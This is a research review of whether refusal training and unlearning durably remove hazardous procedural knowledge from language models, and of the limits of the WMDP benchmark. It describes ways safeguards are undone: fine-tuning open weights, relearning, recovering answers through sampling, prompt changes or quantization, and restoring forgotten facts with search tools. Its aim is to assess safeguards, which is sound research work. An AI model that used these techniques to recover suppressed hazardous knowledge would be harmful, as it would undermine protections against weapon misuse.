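# Durability of refusal training and unlearning for procedural hazardous knowledge in language models

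## Refusal training, unlearning and what durability means

Large language models learn from text that covers biology, chemistry and computer security, so a capable model may be able to help somebody plan an attack with a pathogen, a toxic chemical or malicious code. Developers have two main ways of changing a model to prevent this. Refusal training makes a model decline harmful requests, without aiming to delete what it knows. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has a chosen body of knowledge or a chosen ability. Either may appear to work when a developer tests the model with a few plain questions, but such a test doesn't measure how much work it takes to undo the change, which researchers call durability.

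### How a model acquires and stores knowledge

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and most expensive is pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples and learns to predict how each text continues. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes pretraining runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no consistent tendency to refuse requests.

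A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. The weights stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the temporary numbers that the units compute while processing a particular text, and the activations at a given layer make up the model's representation of that text. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), explains that deleting a fact from the weights is difficult because an edit aimed at one fact can damage others that share the same weights.

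Post-training is everything developers do to the base model afterwards to make it useful and well behaved. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general model on radiology reports. An attacker can use the same process to undo what a developer added with it.

### Declining and not knowing

Refusal training is a form of post-training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method as a combination of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from written examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which it learns to produce answers that people rate highly. If the examples and ratings favour politely refusing certain requests, the model learns to refuse them, but neither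 technique targets the model's underlying knowledge.

Unlearning starts from two collections of text. The forget set holds the content the developer wants to remove, and the retain set holds material on which the model should behave as before. To make a model forget clock repair, for example, a developer might put repair manuals in the forget set and general history and physics in the retain set, then train the model to do badly on the manuals without changing its behaviour on everything else. Topics that belong to both sets, such as the pendulum, are harder to handle.

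Such training may suppress knowledge, making it hard to elicit while it stays in the weights, or remove it from the weights. Refusal training is designed to suppress. Unlearning aims at removal, at least in name, and the field's main dispute is over whether it achieves this. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) defines removal methods as those that target the influence of particular training data on a model's parameters, and suppression methods as those that target information in its outputs. It warns that people who treat the two as interchangeable will misjudge what unlearning can do. Many methods only suppress knowledge, for a practical reason. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, true removal often requires modifying all of a model's parameters, which is hard to do at scale and may harm its other abilities. Even then, it is hard to guarantee that the erasure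 is complete and irreversible.

The strictest test of removal comes from the law of data deletion, where a person asks a company to erase their records. Call the training data D and the forget set F. Retraining from scratch on D without F gives a model that has never seen the forget set, and unlearning succeeds if its result is indistinguishable from that retrained model. Because training involves chance, the comparison is between two distributions of possible models, and in practice researchers accept a small distance between them:

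Dist( Unlearn(model trained on D, F), Train(D without F) ) ≤ τ

where τ is the tolerance. Setting the distance to zero gives exact unlearning, which is out of reach for large models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that only this deserves the name "machine unlearning", and that researchers should find other words for refusal, for lowering the probability of certain outputs and for scrambling internal representations. By their standard even WMDP, the multiple-choice test on which much of the work on hazardous knowledge relies, measures the suppression of a capability.

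They have a point about vocabulary, but the retraining test is a poor safety target for hazardous knowledge. Nobody can list every text that contributed to a skill, and where a subject ends is a policy decision. Yoon and colleagues, for example, ask whether a request to forget Stephen King covers his life, his novels, quotations from them or the films that others made. A more serious problem is that a model might pass the test and still be dangerous. If a model retrained without the repair manuals can work out clock repair from general mechanics, the strict definition allows the unlearned model to keep that ability too. Most work on misuse therefore keeps the looser meaning, in which the knowledge or ability must be removed, whatever data it came from.

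Shankar and colleagues take a middle position and distinguish three levels of unlearning. In behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the unwanted content under standard prompts. Representation-level attenuation weakens the knowledge in the model's internal representations, though it may still be partly recoverable. In true forgetting, the model is equivalent to one retrained without the unwanted content. They judge that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, but no method they reviewed achieves it. Most methods based on further training reach only behavioural suppression.

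### Facts and procedures

A safeguard may affect some kinds of knowledge more than others. Declarative knowledge is knowledge of single facts that can each be stated in a sentence. An example is knowing that an escapement is the part of a mechanical clock that lets the gears advance one tooth at a time and gives the pendulum a small push as they move.

Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to carry out a task in order, including how to notice and correct errors. A clock restorer, for example, lets down the mainspring before separating the plates, cleans and checks the pivots, reassembles the gears, and then listens. A limping tick means that the escapement is releasing unevenly on the two sides of the swing, and the restorer knows what to adjust and how to tell when it is right. Someone can score full marks on a quiz about clock parts and still be unable to reassemble a clock. Building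 a weapon or breaking into a network also depends more on procedural knowledge than on recalling facts.

### Three kinds of access

How much a safeguard can do depends heavily on how much access the user has to the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a scale of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models released with their data and code. Three of its levels matter most for durability.

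| Access | What the user can do | Safeguards that can still act |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | Send text and read the answers | Refusal training and unlearning; filters on inputs and outputs; monitoring; account bans; later fixes |
| Fine-tuning through a provider's service | Also submit training examples and use the resulting model on the provider's machines | Checks on the submitted data; filters, monitoring and bans; refusal training and unlearning, as far as they survive the fine-tuning |
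| Full possession of the weights | Run, retrain or edit the model on private machines, and read or alter its activations | Only what the developer built into the weights, as far as it survives |

A person with prompting access can try adversarial prompting, which is wording inputs to get answers that a safeguard should prevent. The model does not change, and the provider sees the traffic. If the model fails to refuse, an output filter can still block the answer, and a user who keeps trying can lose their account. Because of this layering, which Bengio and colleagues describe as defence in depth, a closed model's refusal training is seldom the only safeguard.

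Fine-tuning through a provider's service lets the customer change a model's weights without holding them. Qi and colleagues include closed models with such a service among those for which refusal training is not enough, because slight changes to the weights can remove it. The provider still has its other safeguards, but Qi and colleagues note that monitoring this fine-tuning may be difficult.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can therefore tamper with it, which means making any change to its weights or internal activations after release. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that monitoring, automatic classifiers and bans all require control over access, which a developer permanently gives up by publishing the weights.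 An honest company that hosts an open-weight model can still put filters around it, but an attacker can run the model without them.

The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. A fix to a closed model reaches every user at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer an update, which users may not install. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. Deletion does little against a motivated person, who may have a private copy or find one posted elsewhere. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would also have a copy that the developer could not recall or update. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

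Open release also has large benefits. Groups that cannot afford to train a leading model can adapt one to a minority language or to medical notes, users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. We want safeguards that survive release because the alternative is to keep dangerous models closed and lose these benefits.

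### Durability as a cost

Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if changes to the weights cannot remove it, or if removing it that way is significantly harder. No one has shown a safeguard in open weights that is impossible to remove, so the second condition matters more, and the useful question is how much effort removal takes, in training steps, data, money or expert time.

They compare durability claims to the ratings of burglary-resistant safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert attacker with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a bank can decide whether that is long enough for the guard to arrive. Claims about language models are more useful when they are just as specific. Nobody can fully test the claim that a model "resists tampering", because it covers every possible change to the weights, but another laboratory can check whether the model resists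 a stated amount of fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues also distinguish between durability in the average case, where a user fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose and may weaken its safeguards by accident, and durability in the worst case, where an adversary is trying to remove them. A safeguard can do well in the average case but add nothing in the worst case, which is the one that matters for catastrophic misuse.

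The comparison with safes makes language model safeguards look stronger than they are. Someone who strips the safeguard from an open-weight model can post the altered copy, and everyone who downloads it can use it without repeating the work, whereas a burglar has to break into each safe separately. Durability therefore depends on how much effort removal takes for the most capable person willing to do it and share the result. That person also doesn't have to finish before a guard arrives.

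Even perfect removal can be undone at a finite cost, because a model can learn what it does not know. Suppose, using invented figures, that fine-tuning a model back to competence in clock repair costs $10 of computing after refusal training and $4,000 after unlearning, while teaching the subject to a similar model that never saw a repair manual costs $5,000. The unlearned model then costs 400 times as much to restore as the one that merely refuses, and fairly close to what it costs to teach the model that never knew the subject. If restoring the unlearned model cost only $50, it would be reasonable to conclude that most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights. Researchers call this recovery of unlearned knowledge through further training "relearning". Its cost measures how much protection unlearning gives, and is also evidence of whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed. An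 adversary who has the weights and the manuals can still teach the model the subject, so Shankar and colleagues' claim that true forgetting would hold against an adversary with the weights is right only about recovering old knowledge.

### The gap between open and closed models in late 2026

Durability matters more because open-weight models are months behind closed ones rather than years. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows daily until the next strong open release. Mozilla's *The state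 of open source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about four months, based on two other sets of measurements.

For cyber abilities, AISI found in July that the best open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. In October, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the gap at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The tests differ, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. GLM-5.3 can build working cyber exploits from start to finish on its own, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judge that it was released without meaningful safeguards. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI also reported that safeguards had barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight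 models.

Defenders have these months to prepare before a frontier ability becomes available without the safeguards of the closed model that first had it. AISI cautions that its figures cover only cyber capabilities, so the length of the equivalent window in biology and chemistry is less certain.

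## Why a multi-step procedure differs from a fact

A developer can check whether a model has forgotten a fact by asking for it in several ways. A procedure is harder to check, because a model that has lost one step may work it out from the remaining steps and its background knowledge. A procedure is also harder to specify as something to unlearn. *How²* (2025), which studies how AI systems learn from instructions, points out that the answer to a how-to question must describe a plan. Many unlearning methods instead represent knowledge as a list of short statements, each linking a subject to an object. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) presents one such method and notes as a limitation that these statements may not easily capture procedural knowledge.

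### When a fact follows from other facts

The most exact account of what removal must achieve comes from work on connected facts. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a model may lose a fact and still know others that imply it. They write each fact as two things and a relation, such as (Camila, child, Wyatt), and add rules for deriving new facts from old ones. The deductive closure of a set of facts is the set itself plus everything that follows from it under the rules. Let K be the facts the model knew before unlearning, U the facts it lost, R the rules and k the target. Deep unlearning succeeds if

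k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where Ω is the deductive closure. In words, the target must no longer follow from what the model still knows. If the model has lost the target but the target still follows, the unlearning is only superficial.

In their example, Camila's child is Wyatt, Wyatt's father is Xavier, and Camila's husband is Xavier. Under one rule, if X's husband is Y's father, then Y is X's child. A developer who removes only the first fact gains little, because anyone who extracts the other two from the model can derive it. Removing either of those two as well prevents this derivation.

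If the model also knows both links from the other side (Xavier's wife is Camila, and Xavier's child is Wyatt), the developer has to remove three facts: the target and both versions of either the father-son link or the marriage. Wu and colleagues call each of these sets a minimal deep unlearning set, meaning that the model could still recover the target if any fact in the set were not removed.

Each method gets two scores. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using the minimal set it came closest to removing completely. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that it kept. In the five-fact family, a method that removes the target and one version of the father-son link has a recall of two thirds and an accuracy of 100%, but the target can still be deduced from the remaining facts.

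Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, wrote 48 rules for deducing relationships from one another, and fine-tuned four fairly small models on the result. They then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. Removing the target fact alone was easy. Deep removal also requires removing enough related facts that the target can't be deduced from the rest, which could mean removing more than ten facts. No method reached 0.8 with any model on both recall (the share of those facts removed) and accuracy (the share of other facts kept). The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, so the model lost nearly a quarter of everything else in the test.

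That loss fell more heavily on other family relationships than on birthplaces and jobs. Wu and colleagues treat this as a drawback, but a developer who wants to remove a whole hazardous subject might welcome some of it. *UIPE* (2025) also reports that training a model to forget one set of texts weakened related knowledge outside that set. The effect stopped growing towards the end of the training, so a developer can't rely on it to weaken every related fact.

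### What one missing step does

Like a derivation, a procedure fails if a necessary step is missing and nothing replaces it. This suggests that a developer could prevent a great deal of misuse by removing very little knowledge from a model.

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to facts. They searched two models for chains of remembered facts that lead to a target, then chose a minimal set of facts that breaks every chain they found. Their targets were 100 facts about the world of Harry Potter, and their main score measures how far unlearning weakened the chains. With one standard unlearning method on the model Gemma4-31B, removing only the targets scored 0.55. Removing every supporting fact scored 1.00, but it changed the model's answers about all the neighbouring facts they tested and reduced its general reasoning test score to zero. Selective removal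 scored 0.69, left 90% of the neighbouring answers unchanged and kept most of the reasoning ability.

The selective approach clearly offers the better trade-off, but it depends on finding all the chains. On the other model, Qwen3.5-27B, the average score fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, perhaps in part because the search missed more of the chains for the added targets. The score also counts a chain as broken once the model gets a single link wrong. This rule is reasonable for family relationships, which are hard to guess, but less reasonable for a practical task, where people can guess, look things up and try again.

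A model that has unlearned the instruction to let down a clock's mainspring before separating the plates can probably work it out if it still knows that a wound spring stores energy and that the plates hold the gears in place. Yoon and colleagues call this a "derived capability", meaning an ability that comes from training on certain texts but extends beyond them. They argue that a model's failure to answer doesn't prove it has lost such a capability. A user who has taken a clock apart before may also not need the instruction, and can add a missing step to the prompt.

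A search engine can also supply the missing piece. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, unlearned the content of a set of novels from a model, which lowered its score on questions about them from 37.9 to 9.7. Giving the same model search tools raised the score to 29.8. In a second test, on public figures, tools raised the unlearned model's score from 44.6 to 68.6, above the original model's 57.7 without tools. Anyone can look up these facts, so the result shows only that unlearning doesn't stop a model from using what it finds, and a step that isn't publicly available would be harder to replace.

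### A procedure with ten steps

Some invented numbers show how these two considerations trade off. Suppose a task has ten steps, a person following the model's advice gets each one right with probability 0.9, and success at one step has no bearing on success at another. The whole task then succeeds about 35% of the time:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Now suppose unlearning removes one step completely, and the model or the user manages to reconstruct it half the time. The chance of success falls to about 19%:

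0.9⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 0.19

The removal would reduce the chance of success to zero if nothing could be reconstructed. Reconstruction limits the reduction to just under half, so someone who can start again after each failure needs about five attempts on average instead of three.

The steps are unlikely to be independent, because a careful person tends to be careful throughout and one misunderstanding can spoil several steps at once. If we don't assume independence, ten steps that each have a 90% chance of success could give the whole task any chance of success from zero to 90%, depending on how much the failures coincide.

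It also leaves out error correction, such as the clock restorer's adjustment after hearing an uneven tick. Suppose the person notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success. A step with a 0.9 chance then succeeds 99% of the time, and a step with a 0.5 chance succeeds 75% of the time. The table applies this to the two cases above and to a third, in which unlearning removes no step entirely but makes the advice on all ten a little worse.

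| Invented case | No second tries | One second try per step |
|---|---|---|
| All ten steps at 0.9 | 35% | 90% |
| One step lost and reconstructed half the time | 19% | 69% |
| All ten steps weakened to 0.7 | 3% | 39% |

On these numbers, a person with the full procedure and the ability to notice and repair mistakes succeeds 90% of the time. Removing one step lowers that to 69%, while removing the ability to repair mistakes lowers it to 35%. Knowledge of how to diagnose a failure may therefore be a better target for unlearning than any single instruction. Weakening every step a little also lowers success more than removing one step, which favors methods that degrade knowledge of a whole subject. The real probabilities can't be inferred from this example because they depend on the task and the user's skill. Second tries also help less in practice, because some mistakes go unnoticed until the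 end or ruin the materials.

### Questions that join several facts

The closest experimental evidence on multi-step chains comes from multi-hop questions, which involve combining two or more facts. For example, answering "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?" requires identifying the CEO and then recalling where that person was born.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Chains*, used unlearning to remove single facts and then asked multi-hop questions that depended on them. With one method on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on those facts fell from 99.2% to 66.8%, but accuracy on the multi-hop questions fell only from 98.1% to 90.0%. Most of the questions involved one forgotten fact, so if the model had needed that fact each time, its accuracy on them should have dropped to about 66%. It evidently had other ways to reach many of the answers, perhaps a direct association between a company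 and a city that skips the person linking them. On a smaller model, Phi-3.5-Mini, accuracy on the facts fell from 89.1% to 36.6%, while multi-hop accuracy rose from 81.4% to 88.5%. The rise may have come from training on the facts to be kept, which accompanied the unlearning.

In August 2026, Qian, Zhang and colleagues published a broader benchmark in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*. They applied six unlearning methods to three open-weight models, using facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books, and wrote multi-hop questions with six logical structures. One structure follows a chain from fact to fact, another eliminates every alternative but one, and another reasons backwards from a false consequence. A method's success on one structure poorly predicted its success on the others. On Llama-3.1-8B, one method removed 63.5% of the model's original accuracy on chain questions but only 27.6%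 on backwards-reasoning questions. In a few cases, accuracy rose after unlearning.

Qian and colleagues then tried to bring the forgotten answers back with three tests, none of which gives the model new information about the subject. One changes how the model samples its answers, one changes the prompt, and one stores the weights at lower precision. Across the 54 combinations of model, unlearning method and test, the recovery rate was higher for multi-hop questions than for single-fact questions in 40, lower in 12 and equal in two. With the simplest unlearning method on Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the sampling test recovered 42.4% of the single-fact answers and 56.3% of the multi-hop ones.

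Many of the gaps are only a few percentage points, and chance may account for part of the pattern. A model sometimes misses a hard question it could have answered, and a correct answer on another attempt then looks like recovered knowledge. Still, a developer who tests only with direct questions will probably overestimate how much the model has forgotten.

The benchmark tests facts rather than procedures, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. A multi-hop question, like a procedure, requires the model to combine several pieces, but each piece is something to recall, whereas a step in clock repair may require judgement about what the restorer sees and hears. The restorer can also tell from the clock when a step has gone wrong, while a quiz question gives no such feedback. It is therefore unclear whether procedures would be easier or harder to recover than these chains of facts.

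### Content that stays in the written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This matters for procedures because the user wants the intermediate steps, while someone who asks a factual question can usually ignore everything except the final answer.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, tested two reasoning models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on WMDP after applying RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's representations of the forget set. Judged by final answers, the method worked, with accuracy falling from 62% to 31% on the smaller model and from 76% to 31% on the larger, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

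They then had another language model sort each piece of written reasoning into one of four categories:

1. It contains only irrelevant material.
2. It adds knowledge relevant to the question.
3. It correctly rules out at least one wrong option.
4. It points to the right answer.

Wang, Fan and colleagues counted the last three as leaks, meaning that the reasoning held relevant content. Unlearning with RMU reduced the share of reasoning that leaked from 72.5% to 19.7% in the smaller model and from 86.5% to 31.2% in the larger one. The measure is broad, since reasoning that eliminates one wrong option counts the same as reasoning that reveals the answer.

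Reasoning models also tend to stop and reconsider, often with a word such as "wait", which helps them correct themselves. Penalising such words during unlearning made almost no difference on the smaller model, where 19.6% of the reasoning still leaked. A modified method, R²MU, also scrambles the representations of the model's reasoning about the forget set, and uses worked mathematics to preserve its general reasoning. It reduced leakage to 1% on the smaller model and zero on the larger, and kept average scores on mathematics and science close to the originals.

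A later study, *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, October 2026), makes this success look less complete. Maccoby and Wang trained models on invented authors, tried to make them forget some of those authors, and asked open-ended questions. They scored forgetting from 0 to 1, separately for the answers and the written reasoning. On an 8-billion-parameter model, four ordinary methods scored at most 0.675 for answers and 0.768 for reasoning, so information leaked in both. R²MU scored 1.0 for answers and at least 0.999 for reasoning. But on 95% to 100% of prompts about forgotten authors, the model's reasoning collapsed into repetitive or incoherent text, usually without reaching an answer.

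The two studies used different questions, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the first study's scale would count incoherent text as irrelevant, and therefore as a success. Its checks on reasoning ability also used other subjects, so some of the near-zero leakage may come from the same kind of collapse. This could be acceptable for hazardous knowledge, because nobody can follow gibberish. However, gibberish is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, since suppression could also produce it.

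Maccoby and Wang's own method, REDaCT, avoids the collapse by leaving the weights unchanged. A separate detector reads the reasoning sentence by sentence. It cuts the text off at the first leak, and the system then inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards saying it doesn't know. REDaCT scored 1.0 for answers and between 0.977 and 1.0 for reasoning, and the model declined coherently every time. Like other filters, it protects only a model that a company hosts. Maccoby and Wang also note that the detector may have difficulty detecting leaks spread over several sentences, which is how a procedure would normally appear.

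### No direct test of a whole procedure

No public benchmark appears to remove a complete procedure from a model and then test whether the model can still guide somebody through the task. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (Shi and Wang, September 2026) has the closest benchmark, which uses simulated household chores and online shopping. It aims to make an agent, a system in which a language model carries out a task through a series of actions, forget one particular sequence of actions. In the paper's example, an agent has learned from a tampered demonstration to run a microwave while putting an alarm clock on a desk. Running a microwave is harmless and often useful, so the developer wants the agent to forget this sequence but still be able to run a microwave.

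Shi and Wang argue that methods which split such a sequence into separate questions and answers lose the connections between its steps. Their method treats the unwanted sequence as a unit, ranking it during training below every attempt the agent makes at the task. They report that this removes the sequences while preserving the agent's success rate. The benchmark is a poor model of hazardous knowledge, because the agent is supposed to keep completing the task by another route, whereas the developer wants every route to fail when the procedure is dangerous. One of the benchmark's measures is an exact match between action sequences, so a sequence would count as removed if the agent changed a single action.

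Other researchers have removed whole skills, which are broader than a procedure. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, cut performance on skills such as mathematics and Python coding by more than 80%, usually with less than a 10% loss elsewhere. Their most successful technique detects questions that require the skill and makes the model abstain, so it suppresses the skill. *Reveal and Release* (2025) describes an unlearning method that reduced a model's score on a demanding coding test to zero while preserving its mathematical ability. It's hard to know what such a score means. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), which removed coding ability by deleting parts of a model, leaves open whether the model lost the principles of programming or only the ability to handle prompts that look like programming tasks.

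*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that researchers study the unlearning of hazardous knowledge, both factual and procedural, mainly through WMDP-style tests. These tests use multiple-choice questions, which never ask a model to carry out a task. The evidence that procedures need different treatment is therefore indirect, and comes from chains of facts, written reasoning and arithmetic with invented numbers. It gives good reason to doubt that a model has lost a procedure just because it fails direct questions about it. It doesn't establish that procedures are harder to remove than facts, and they could be easier, since small losses at every step multiply.

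## How tests measure hazardous knowledge and what they miss

Most claims that a model has lost hazardous knowledge rely on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. When Li, Pan and colleagues introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), AI companies kept their tests of dangerous abilities private, and each test covered only a few routes to harm. WMDP is public, covers many topics and needs no expert to grade the answers.

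### How WMDP works

The benchmark has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, each with four options. Academics and technical consultants first described the stages an attacker would go through, then wrote questions that might come up at each stage. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the dataset cost more than $200,000 to build. Many of the biology questions come from published papers. About 880 of the cybersecurity questions require the model to interpret code or a record of network traffic, so they test a skill as well as memory.

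To score a model, a program shows it the question with the options labelled A to D and reads off the probability that the model gives to each letter. The most probable letter counts as the answer, and the model gets no chance to reason in writing first. Blind guessing scores 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × 0.25

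Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 63.7% on the biology questions before Li and colleagues applied their unlearning method, RMU, and 31.2% afterwards. By this formula, the share of questions it answered correctly without guessing fell from about 52% to about 8%.

Researchers usually report a second score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, to show that the model still works. In a typical recent result, accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5% while the MMLU score fell by less than one point (*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, 2026). But a large loss in one subject may barely change the MMLU average. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by only one point but halved its score on MMLU's virology questions.

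### Why the questions are proxies

A public test of how to make a weapon would help people make one, so Li and colleagues instead wrote questions about precursors, neighbours or components of the hazardous knowledge. A test of clock repair written this way might cover how springs store energy (a precursor), watch repair (a neighbour) and how to clean a pivot (a component), but not clock repair itself. Li and colleagues removed questions that experts flagged as too sensitive. Two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content.

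A proxy is useful only if a model that loses the proxy knowledge also loses the hazardous knowledge it stands for. Li and colleagues tested this with 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on this private set was similar to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after RMU. This is evidence that unlearning carried over from the milder public questions to more dangerous knowledge, but it comes from one model, one method and one subject. The private questions were also written by the same process and in the same format as the public ones, so the result doesn't show whether the model had lost any whole procedure.

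Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be harmless because it can't combine what it knows into a sequence of steps. Unlearning research relies on the claim about low scores, which I think is weaker for unlearned models than for ordinary ones. Unlike ordinary training, unlearning trains a model to do badly on hazardous material, so a low score afterwards could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model still has it but no longer shows it in this format.

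Li and colleagues also list several limits of WMDP. Multiple-choice questions may miss hazards that appear only when a model works through a whole task. A model may have memorised answers from papers in its training data without understanding them. The questions stay fixed as threats change, and the test doesn't show whether a model would give a user the information in a helpful and timely way. They warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety, and suggest that tests based on open-ended conversation may be better for future models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the wider field, likewise treats a lower WMDP score as a proxy that doesn't show that hazardous knowledge has been completely or robustly removed.

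### Choosing an option and producing a plan

Suppose a question on a clock repair quiz is what to do before separating the plates, and one of the four options is to let down the mainspring. A model can choose that option because it looks more sensible than the others. To guide a repair, the model has to mention the step unprompted, at the right point in the procedure, and explain what to do if the spring sticks.

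A model can therefore score well on a multiple-choice test but fail to write a coherent plan. It may identify every step correctly but put the steps in the wrong order or contradict itself partway through. A model with refusal training may also be able to give the whole procedure but refuse to do so. WMDP doesn't detect refusals because its scoring program uses only the probabilities of the four answer letters. Researchers measure refusal with separate benchmarks.

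A model can also fail a quiz and still be able to do the task. The quiz may test details that the task doesn't require, such as who invented a particular escapement. A model that can't name the right option immediately may still work it out if allowed to reason in writing. The multi-hop experiments also showed that a model can fail a direct question about a fact and still answer questions that seem to depend on it.

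Tests of related abilities can give different impressions of how capable a model is. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports two tests of laboratory troubleshooting. On 350 questions about virology experiments, every model scored above the human average of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, which required a short written answer, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. The tests also differ in subject and in the people whose scores they use for comparison, so the answer format explains only part of the difference.

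### Questions that can be answered without reading them

The simple formula for guessing assumes that a model without the knowledge guesses at random. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that this assumption is badly wrong for WMDP's biology questions, where always choosing the longest option scores 46%.

They then gave three language models the four options without the question. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, had a reported knowledge cutoff three months before WMDP's release, so it probably hadn't memorised the test. All three models chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often choose the right answer on other popular benchmarks without seeing the question, and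 that several models change rank when they have to write their own answers.

One of two remedies O'Brien and colleagues offer is a subset of 868 questions, which leaves out the 405 that all three models got right. A model they had trained on ordinary text scored 73.3% on the excluded questions and 43.2% on the remaining ones. But the filter may remove some good questions, because a model may spot the one true statement among three false ones by knowing biology rather than by using a trick.

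The other remedy is a fill-in version with 1,076 questions. The model never sees the four options together. A program instead attaches each option to the question in turn and measures how probable the model finds it as a continuation. Because a long answer has more words to get wrong, the program averages over the answer's length. For an answer a made of n pieces of text, the score is

score(a) = (1/n) × [log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … + log p(aₙ)]

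where each probability takes into account the question and the earlier pieces of the answer. The option with the highest score counts as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the other options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

The fill-in version stops the model from comparing options, but the model still doesn't have to produce an answer, because the program supplies four and one of them is always right. The choice of format also affects which safeguard looks better. O'Brien and colleagues compared models trained on filtered text with models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice subset, and filtering did slightly better on the fill-in version.

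Researchers usually treat 25% as the ideal score after unlearning, but these shortcuts mean that someone who knows no biology and is good at tests should score much higher. O'Brien and colleagues' most heavily filtered model, which had seen little of the relevant biology, still scored 39.9% on the full set of questions. Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% after RMU, well below the 46% it could have scored by always picking the longest option. This suggests that RMU disturbed how the model processes biology questions as well as, or instead of, removing what it knew. A score near 25% is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than it first appears, although the comparison is rough because the two models differ and some biology probably got through the filter.

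### What the forget set can teach

Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, checked whether the texts that Li and colleagues supply for unlearning on WMDP contain the answers to the benchmark's questions. Unlearning is usually said to lower WMDP scores by removing hazardous knowledge contained in these texts, called the forget set. They took the words of seven or more letters from each correct answer, dropped very common ones, and searched the forget set for the rest. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions, but for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

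Many of the matches are accidental. Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity matches and judged that only one reflected shared knowledge. In another match, the word "address" linked a question about computer memory to a passage about network hardware. They estimate that the forget set teaches the answers to about 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions.

Five examples are too few to support a figure that precise, since one genuine match in five is compatible with a true rate of a few per cent or of more than half. The search may also miss real overlap, because a text can contain an answer in different words and some answers contain no long words. The contrast between the two subjects is more convincing because it fits how Li and colleagues collected the texts. Their biology forget set includes the papers the question writers worked from. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-sharing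 site GitHub for keywords and used a language model to select the most relevant passages.

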